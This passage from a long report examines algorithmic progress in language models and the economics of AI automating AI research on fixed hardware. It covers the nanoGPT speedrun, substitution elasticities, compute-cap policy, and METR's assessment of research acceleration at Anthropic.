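| Later improvements, many of them from the speedrun, 2024 to 2026 | About 9× |

On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation therefore accounted for about 36% of the fall in cost. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, because OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. Karpathy also used different tests in 2024 and 2026 to decide whether a model had matched GPT-2.

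The effect of data is especially hard to measure. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning with less than 10 billion tokens, whereas OpenAI had used perhaps 100 billion. But OpenAI had probably shown the model the same text about ten times, while Karpathy used fresh text. Gundlach estimates that better text alone accounted for a gain of 2× to 4×, and the rest of the tenfold gain came from using text more sensibly. Better data did not contribute to the 31-fold speedup in the competition, since every contestant used the same collection.

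### Whether the speedrun contradicts the small gains

The speedrun appears at first to agree well with the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach calculates that the operations needed to train a GPT-2-sized model on fixed data fell by a factor of 1.61 a year from 2019 to 2026. The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implied almost the same rate, a factor of 1.58 a year, for models of about that scale from 2012 to 2023.

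The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the second rate includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which happened before GPT-2. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that contestants tuned their programs to the target, but also thinks the experiments probably missed some useful inventions. The experiments tested a handful of famous components, while the speedrun accumulated dozens of improvements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an estimate closer to that of the experiments, with a gain of probably less than 10× since 2018 from better learning algorithms other than the transformer, or about 30% a year.

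All these rates are well below the 3× a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models in general, which would have cut the compute needed more than 2,000-fold in seven years. The speedrun therefore supports the finding that algorithms have improved more slowly at small scale. It also shows that this improvement can continue for years without larger machines.

### What people and AI systems contributed

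Most of the speedrun's progress came from shallow or moderately deep ideas. METR sorted the records by how difficult the idea was, from trivial settings changes to new research that others widely adopted. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas, such as Muon, made it a further 1.5 times faster or so, though they appeared throughout the competition.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. The agent Aster improved how the program reads memory, Locus combined several steps of the loss calculation into one, and Station found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, an error that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but noted that recent human records looked similar. Four cases are too few to show that AI systems have shallower ideas than people. The teams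 did not disclose how much compute they used, and METR does not know how many attempts failed or how closely people guided the agents.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR later tried to compare the costs by interviewing two leading contestants and having an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. At this rate, the whole speedup, 33× by then, would have taken about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work.

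The agents in METR's test found their first improvements for less money than people did, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, including the cost of experiments. METR (2026) also warns that it is hard to generalise from published examples of AI contributions, because people mostly report successes.

The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on another version of the speedrun, in which contestants may change only the optimiser and try to use as few training steps as possible. The agents were good at testing settings and combining known methods, but had trouble finding new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. In later results from Prime Intellect, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record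 of 2,600.

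## Economic models of research on fixed hardware

The speedrun's contestants worked on a fixed machine and had limited time to think. If AI systems took over AI research, thinking time would stop being scarce. A company might have the equivalent of a hundred times as many researchers with the same stock of chips.

Economists model research on fixed hardware as a production process with labour and compute as inputs. Their forecasts depend on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, and on whether each improvement in software leads to enough extra research to produce the next one.

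### Replacing experiments with thought

The usual model is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all measured relative to today's levels. The weight on compute is γ. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

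Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and compute stays fixed at 1. Research effort then rises as follows.

| σ | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, researchers eventually have far more ideas than they can test, and only more compute would speed up their work. Whitfill and colleagues in effect assume this when they make experiment compute the only input that limits discovery. When σ is 1 or more, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute.

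The maximum for σ below 1 also depends heavily on compute's weight. It equals

γ^(−σ/(1−σ))

At a σ of 0.83, the maximum is 32 if compute has half the weight, but only about 7.6 if it has two thirds. A company that minimises its costs spends on the two inputs in proportion to their weights at current levels. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If compute accounted for the rest, two thirds would be the better guess for its weight.

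### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company should buy more compute per researcher, and the increase should be larger if the two easily substitute for each other (a higher σ). If the relative price of compute halves, a cost-minimising company raises compute per researcher by 41% when σ is 0.5 and doubles it when σ is 1.

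Compute per employee rose much faster than the price of compute fell, and the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, was 2.58. At that value, halving the price of compute relative to labour makes a company buy about six times as much compute per researcher, and extra labour could easily replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which an experiment is useful only if its size keeps pace with the company's largest models. The input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. Each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they do not seem to have replaced these experiments with labour. Whitfill and Wu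 estimated σ at −0.10 in this version. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. They consist of 27 annual observations, and nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went to research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Later estimates for the same company and year suggest that experiments used nine times as much compute as the final training runs.

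Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, because the error would affect only the constant term in the fitted equation. If the true ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because assuming a constant ratio implies that every company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments each year, so the estimate contains no information about what companies did when that number changed.

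Companies also bought chips because they expected better models based on scaling laws and because investors supplied the money, so price may not have been the main reason. If so, the rise in compute per employee is weak evidence of whether a researcher could have done the same job with fewer experiments.

### The case against a tight bottleneck

Most estimates from other industries put σ below 1. One study found 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, a similar value would limit AI research to between five and six times its present speed, however many AI researchers joined. Tom Davidson reports in Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks that economic estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the maximum between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

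Davidson thinks these figures overstate the bottleneck. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

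Substitution may also become easier with time. Estimates of how easily one input can replace another tend to be higher over longer periods, and the economist Chad Jones suggests that this is because people invent new ways of producing things when one input becomes abundant. A factory might take decades to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. In principle, enough of them could even replace an experiment by doing all of its arithmetic themselves, but this wouldn't help on fixed hardware, because the AI researchers also run on chips and would use far more computation than the experiment.

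A more practical argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same hardware. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller ones. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. Davidson argues that the sceptic's view would have predicted a slowdown as a result, and that none happened.

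That history is good evidence that research doesn't strictly need frontier-sized experiments. It is weaker evidence about research under a hardware freeze, because researchers had more total compute every year, and some older inventions became more valuable as training runs grew. Both could have hidden a slowdown in discovery.

Davidson's remaining arguments rely more on judgement. Researchers with unlimited thinking time could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the training process. Davidson therefore thinks it implausible that the maximum speed of progress is below 10 times the present speed, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times. Researchers can also improve AI in several ways, such as by improving the tools around a model, and the way that needs the least compute could determine how fast AI improves.

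Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. If labour and compute have equal weights, compute would then hardly slow the early stages of an explosion and would start to matter after labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. But if compute has two thirds of the weight, the lower end of that range gives the maximum of 7.6 calculated above, which Davidson considers too low to be plausible. Anyone who accepts the higher weight therefore has to assume a σ closer to 1 or give up the intuition that the maximum speed must be higher.

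### Whether each improvement pays for the next

Even without a bottleneck, progress accelerates only if the returns to research are high enough. In a 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expressed these returns as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research workforce. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more work than the last. If r is 2, each doubling takes 41% more work than the one before but has twice the workforce, so it takes about 71% as long.

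| r | Growth in the work needed per doubling | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2× | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.78× | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.41× | 0.71 |

If the first doubling takes six months and r is 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If r is 1, software grows exponentially, and every doubling takes six months. If r is 0.5, the next three doublings take one, two and four years. Because r should fall as software nears its limits, even an explosion that starts with a high r would eventually slow down.

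An r above 1 is enough only if compute does not hold research back. Whitfill and Wu find that the threshold for r remains 1 if σ is above 1. If σ equals 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when labour and compute have equal weights. If σ is below 1, there is no lasting explosion unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without help from AI.

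These conditions assume that better software increases the workforce but not the number of useful experiments. If it doubles both, research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the threshold for r returns to 1. So the dispute over σ is partly about how large experiments have to be. Better software relieves the shortage of experiments if small runs remain informative as models improve, but not if experiments have to grow with the largest models.

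Economists estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, both on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency and inputs both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while inputs triple, r is about 2.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates, with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Eth and Davidson gave a range from 1 to 4. Most of these estimates are above 1, but nearly all the uncertainty ranges include 1. The estimates may also be too high for fixed hardware if some algorithms bring larger gains at larger scale, because growing training runs would then have inflated past progress.

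Training time is a separate obstacle. A better training method does not produce a better AI researcher until somebody has trained a model with it, and a large run takes months. Eth and Davidson expected this to slow an explosion but not prevent it, because a company can use part of each gain to shorten the next run.

Suppose r is 2 and the company uses a quarter of each doubling of software, on a logarithmic scale, to shorten training. Each training run then takes 84% as long as the last, and the workforce grows by 68% per doubling instead of 100%. As a result, each doubling of software also takes 84% as long as the last, compared with 71% if training took no time. Progress still accelerates, but more gradually. Some improvements, such as software that lets existing models run faster, need no new training run.

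In a later paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden turned such estimates into a forecast that assumes AI fully automates AI research. They gave a probability of about 60% that software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

In the essay on bottlenecks, Forethought puts the chance of at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%. If ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by 12 a year, a 100,000-fold gain would equal a little over four and a half years of progress. The two forecasts are therefore roughly consistent, but they are not independent, since Davidson worked on both.

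Other forecasters have been more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median probability of 20% that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave a median of 8%. Both figures also account for hardware growth and the possibility that automated research arrives later.

### How much each gain in capability must contribute

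Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. They ask how much more productive research becomes each time AI improves by one unit, and they calculate how large this effect must be for progress to accelerate without further growth in chips or staff. In their model, progress does so if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

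The return to research is the same ratio of growth rates as r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs seem to have grown about threefold a year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the common scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from many benchmarks. Multiplying effective compute by e, or about 2.7, adds about 6.5 points, so the condition becomes

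1 × (gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

and the required gain is about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. More simply, an algorithm that is worth ten times as much compute would have to make research about ten times as productive.

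The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold increase.

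Even 9% is probably too high. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would imply about 4% per point. Labour is also only one input to research, so doubling what engineers accomplish does not double research effort. Companies also used far more inference compute on AI assistants over this period, so some of the gain came from using more chips and would not recur on fixed hardware.

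The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, while research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may have begun to grow much faster, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

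Crossing the threshold once might speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the compute that process uses, training becomes only twice as efficient. AI may help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster on a chip, and least with new architectures, whose value can be confirmed only in a large training run. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

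The same could happen to AI's abilities. Research agents might become very good at improving measurable parts of training, which would speed up further work of that kind, while AI improved slowly at tasks that depend on scarce data. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate, but AI's usefulness to the rest of the economy would not accelerate as much.

In this model, if experiments could not keep up, the gain per point would fall, because better AI would add less and less to research effort. An estimate from the past two years, when companies kept adding chips, may therefore not apply if they stop. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. They leave it out of the calculation because they expect it to work more slowly than software improvements.

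### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

Standard models add up research labour as if quality and quantity were interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. In this model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

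Efficiency alone is not enough, because people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and there is unlimited AI labour for them, research effort is at most

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the human workforce and σ measures how well one task can replace another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and they cannot replace each other at all, the limit is ten times what the human staff could do alone. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, it is about 370 times.

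Capability alone is not enough either, because it spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Total research effort cannot exceed that of the human and AI workforces combined. If a company has 1,000 researchers and its chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 more, automating every task can at most double what the people could do alone. Further growth requires AI systems that do more work on the same chips.

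An explosion therefore requires a return above 1 on both measures. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.51× a year and research staff about 2.36×, so the return on efficiency is

log 2.51 ÷ log 2.36 ≈ 1.07

The capability estimate comes from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's test that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a return on capability of 3.45, well above the threshold. The calculation assumes that AI research has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's test, and that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI.

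Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are poor and the ranges reflect disagreement among published estimates. Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws, which is a firmer result. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

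The sources that Tadepalli combines give widely different estimates of that growth. A study based on the prices of open models implies 3.2× a year, while the part of past progress that did not depend on scale implies about 1.09×. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning everything else in the model.

The central estimate is so close to 1 that leaving out experiment compute also matters. Tadepalli counts only staff as past research inputs, but the world's stock of AI chips grew faster, at about 3.3× a year according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If experiment compute grew at that rate and had half the weight, research inputs grew about 2.8× a year and the return on efficiency falls to about 0.9, which means progress on fixed hardware would slow down. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model describes how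 AI labour could replace human labour and cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion.

The models thus mean different things by fixed hardware.

| Model | Compute held fixed | Main simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu | Experiment, inference and training compute | A company cannot move chips from one use to another |
| Eth and Davidson | All hardware | σ is 1, so experiments impose no absolute limit |
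| Cunningham and colleagues | Training, experiment and inference compute | The calculation combines all research inputs into one |
| Tadepalli | Inference compute | The model has no experiment or training compute |

### What a cap on research compute would do

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has applied this kind of reasoning to policy in Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap research compute. They estimate that a 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, but this depends on what counts towards the cap. The cap covers experiments, final training runs, producing training data, and the AI systems a company runs to help with any of these. It also covers safety research that makes models more capable. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for such work and another 2% to serve customers in ways that also supply training material. Going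 from 66% to 15% would cut the compute available for improving models by a factor of 4.4.

This broad definition makes the cap's effect less sensitive to σ than that of a cap on experiments alone. If a company could run fewer experiments but unlimited AI researchers, the effect would depend on how well thinking replaces experiments. Under the proposed cap, AI researchers and experiments share the same limited processing power. In the production function above, cutting both inputs by a factor of 4.4 cuts research effort by the same factor at any σ. Only human researchers, whom the cap does not restrict, could soften the effect.

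A rough calculation shows how such a cut could produce a delay of about a year. Suppose the research remaining before an explosion needs a fixed amount of compute, and a company whose stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year would finish it in one year. With 4.4 times less compute throughout, the company would need about two years. If the speed of research rose only with the square root of compute, perhaps because many parallel projects duplicate each other, the delay would be about eight months. The cap would also allow more compute as companies buy more chips. At 3.3-fold annual growth, 15% of a company's total compute would equal 66% of its original total after about 15 months.

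The delay also assumes that companies obey the cap. They could hide work on outside computers or label it as something else. Larsen and Dean think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, it could use 21% while reporting 15%, and research would have 40% more compute than intended. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to make advanced AI safe, and propose using the time to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

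An alternative to capping companies' research compute is to require them to use older AI models for research. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge the two policies to be about equally good, slightly prefer the cap, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a delay in using new models has more of its effect later, when those models would be doing more of the work.

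Restricting only the final training run would achieve much less. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The company can keep running experiments and AI researchers during the delay, then use their findings in the model it eventually trains.

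## Evidence from inside AI companies

Outsiders can estimate the size of a company's final training runs, but they have to guess how much compute its experiments used and how good its unreleased models are. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed some of this, partly because of a debate over whether to slow AI development.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and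 Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it uses access and tokens they provide.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

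The public part of the evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters because solving 20 more tasks is a large improvement if they are far harder than the ones a model could already solve, but a small one if they are only slightly harder.

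The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.9 may not be an overestimate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. These newer internal models make it more likely that Anthropic's pace has changed lastingly. The released models alone could also be explained by one large jump, with Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace.

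The benchmarks alone are therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR is more confident in a doubling partly because of evidence that Anthropic redacted, including most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to give its judgment some weight.

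METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Training compute was still growing and may have contributed as much as before, but software progress must have sped up more than overall progress did. Estimates from past models roughly suggest that training compute and software each supplied half of the earlier progress. If so, and if compute kept its old pace, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast, since (1 + 2.8) ÷ 2 = 1.9.

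### Faster researchers and faster research

METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

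Measures of individual productivity give much larger numbers than the benchmarks. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

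In a personal analysis that others at METR disagree with, Kwa (2026) considers what a similar figure for code implies about researchers' productivity. Every model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher achieves, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. But labour is only one input to research, so the company's AI models need not improve twice as fast.

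Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. Its public risk report of August 2026 put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

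### The part played by extra experiments

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to run many more of them once AI made its researchers more productive. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which is the general production function with σ equal to 1:

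speed of software progress ∝ (K · L)^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the number of researchers, C is experiment compute, and K is the factor by which AI multiplies each researcher's productivity. If K doubles while C stays the same, a small increase in compute adds about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as much progress as before. A company that was content with its old amount of compute should now buy more, and if the price stays the same, it should keep buying until C has also doubled.

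Software progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from AI's direct effect and 45% from the extra compute. Applying this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI gives 44% for AI assistance (0.55 × 80%) and 36% for experiment compute (0.45 × 80%). The other 20% still comes from factors such as hiring.

The result depends on the exponents and on how much experiment compute Anthropic added. In the table, METR's 80% remains the total for AI and compute together.

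| Assumption | AI's part of that total | AI's part of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Labour has an exponent of one third, and compute grows as much as K | 33% | 27% |
| Tadepalli's exponents, and compute grows as much as K | 55% | 44% |
| The same exponents, and compute grows only as the square root of K | 71% | 57% |
| The same exponents, and each doubling of compute makes more compute 2.4 times as expensive | 80% | 64% |
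| Labour has an exponent of 0.9, and compute grows as much as K | 90% | 72% |
| Compute does not grow in response to K | 100% | 80% |

The first row assumes that each input matters in proportion to what companies spend on it, with researchers' pay at a third of the cost. A labour exponent of 0.9 would be hard to reconcile with that spending.

A rising cost of compute is more plausible, because extra chips for experiments may have to come from training or from serving customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives Tadepalli's threshold as about 2.5, close to the 2.4 in the table. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, AI's share of the total stays below 75% even when each doubling makes further compute four times as expensive. Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips,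 but AI's share would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a company that constantly reviews how it uses its chips.

Some remarks by Anthropic's staff support Tadepalli. Barlark quotes one researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. Tadepalli, however, works out what a well-run company should have done but does not measure whether Anthropic did it, and the available spending figures do not show this either. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Steady fourfold annual growth would not by itself make progress speed up, because that would require experiment compute to have grown faster than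 it used to.

METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by "due to AI". If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the purchase and its results too. Both figures could then be right, METR's 80% as a statement about causes and Tadepalli's 44% as a statement about inputs.

The inputs would matter more if the supply of chips stopped growing. If AI and extra experiment compute together produced all of the 2.8-fold speedup in software progress calculated above, then K is 2.8. Without the extra compute, the same AI assistance would have sped up software progress by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times, and total progress by about 1.4 times instead of 1.9. Even these estimates overstate progress without new chips, because the AI assistants need chips too.

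The formula also provides a check on the Slack polls. A true twelvefold gain in labour would have sped up software progress by a factor of 3.9 even without extra experiments, well above 2.8. So either the staff overestimated their gains, or thinking replaces experiments less easily than the formula assumes.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR was assessing Anthropic, which can keep buying chips, so the finding is weaker evidence against the dependence claim than it seems. Tadepalli argues that experiment compute will not hold Anthropic back because the company can get more of it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful part for judging what happens if chips run out.

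### Late gains from reinforcement learning

The commentator nostalgebraist suggests a different cause, the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. Companies used little compute for this stage at first, so they could increase that amount very quickly without speeding up the growth of total training compute. If total training compute grows fourfold a year and a company raises the share for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% in two years, compute for that stage grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double again, so compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than fourfold a year for long.

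*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on compute. That length had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

Reinforcement learning can produce gains of the right size. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining losses were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives a larger example from OpenAI. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If AECI points are equivalent to points on Epoch AI's index, the 22-point gap corresponds to about 30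 times as much effective compute.

Anthropic released all three Claude models before October 2025, so reinforcement learning was already raising the earlier rate that METR compares with the later one. Reinforcement learning can explain the acceleration only if its contribution grew a good deal after that date. It could be one of the factors that METR thinks mattered in late 2025, but it explains a lasting acceleration less well, because the early gains should fade and METR's data on unreleased models suggest that the faster pace had continued.

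Even if nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration would come from both hardware and algorithms. Working out how to make reinforcement learning useful at scale was algorithmic progress, but each later increase in its compute would count as hardware. A company with a fixed stock of chips could still switch to reinforcement learning by taking compute from pretraining, but only once.

### OpenAI's loss curve

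In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 means the model gives the correct next token about 17% more probability on average.

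Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining, so its late arrival cannot directly explain this change. More training compute, better data or a better algorithm could each lower the loss, and telling these causes apart would require knowing every model's training compute. Anthropic is the only company for which METR ruled out faster growth in training compute.

OpenAI's earlier choices may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. For part of that time, OpenAI was concentrating on the later stages of training. If it then returned to larger pretraining runs, some of the recent fall in loss is a recovery from a slowdown the company chose.

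The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this.

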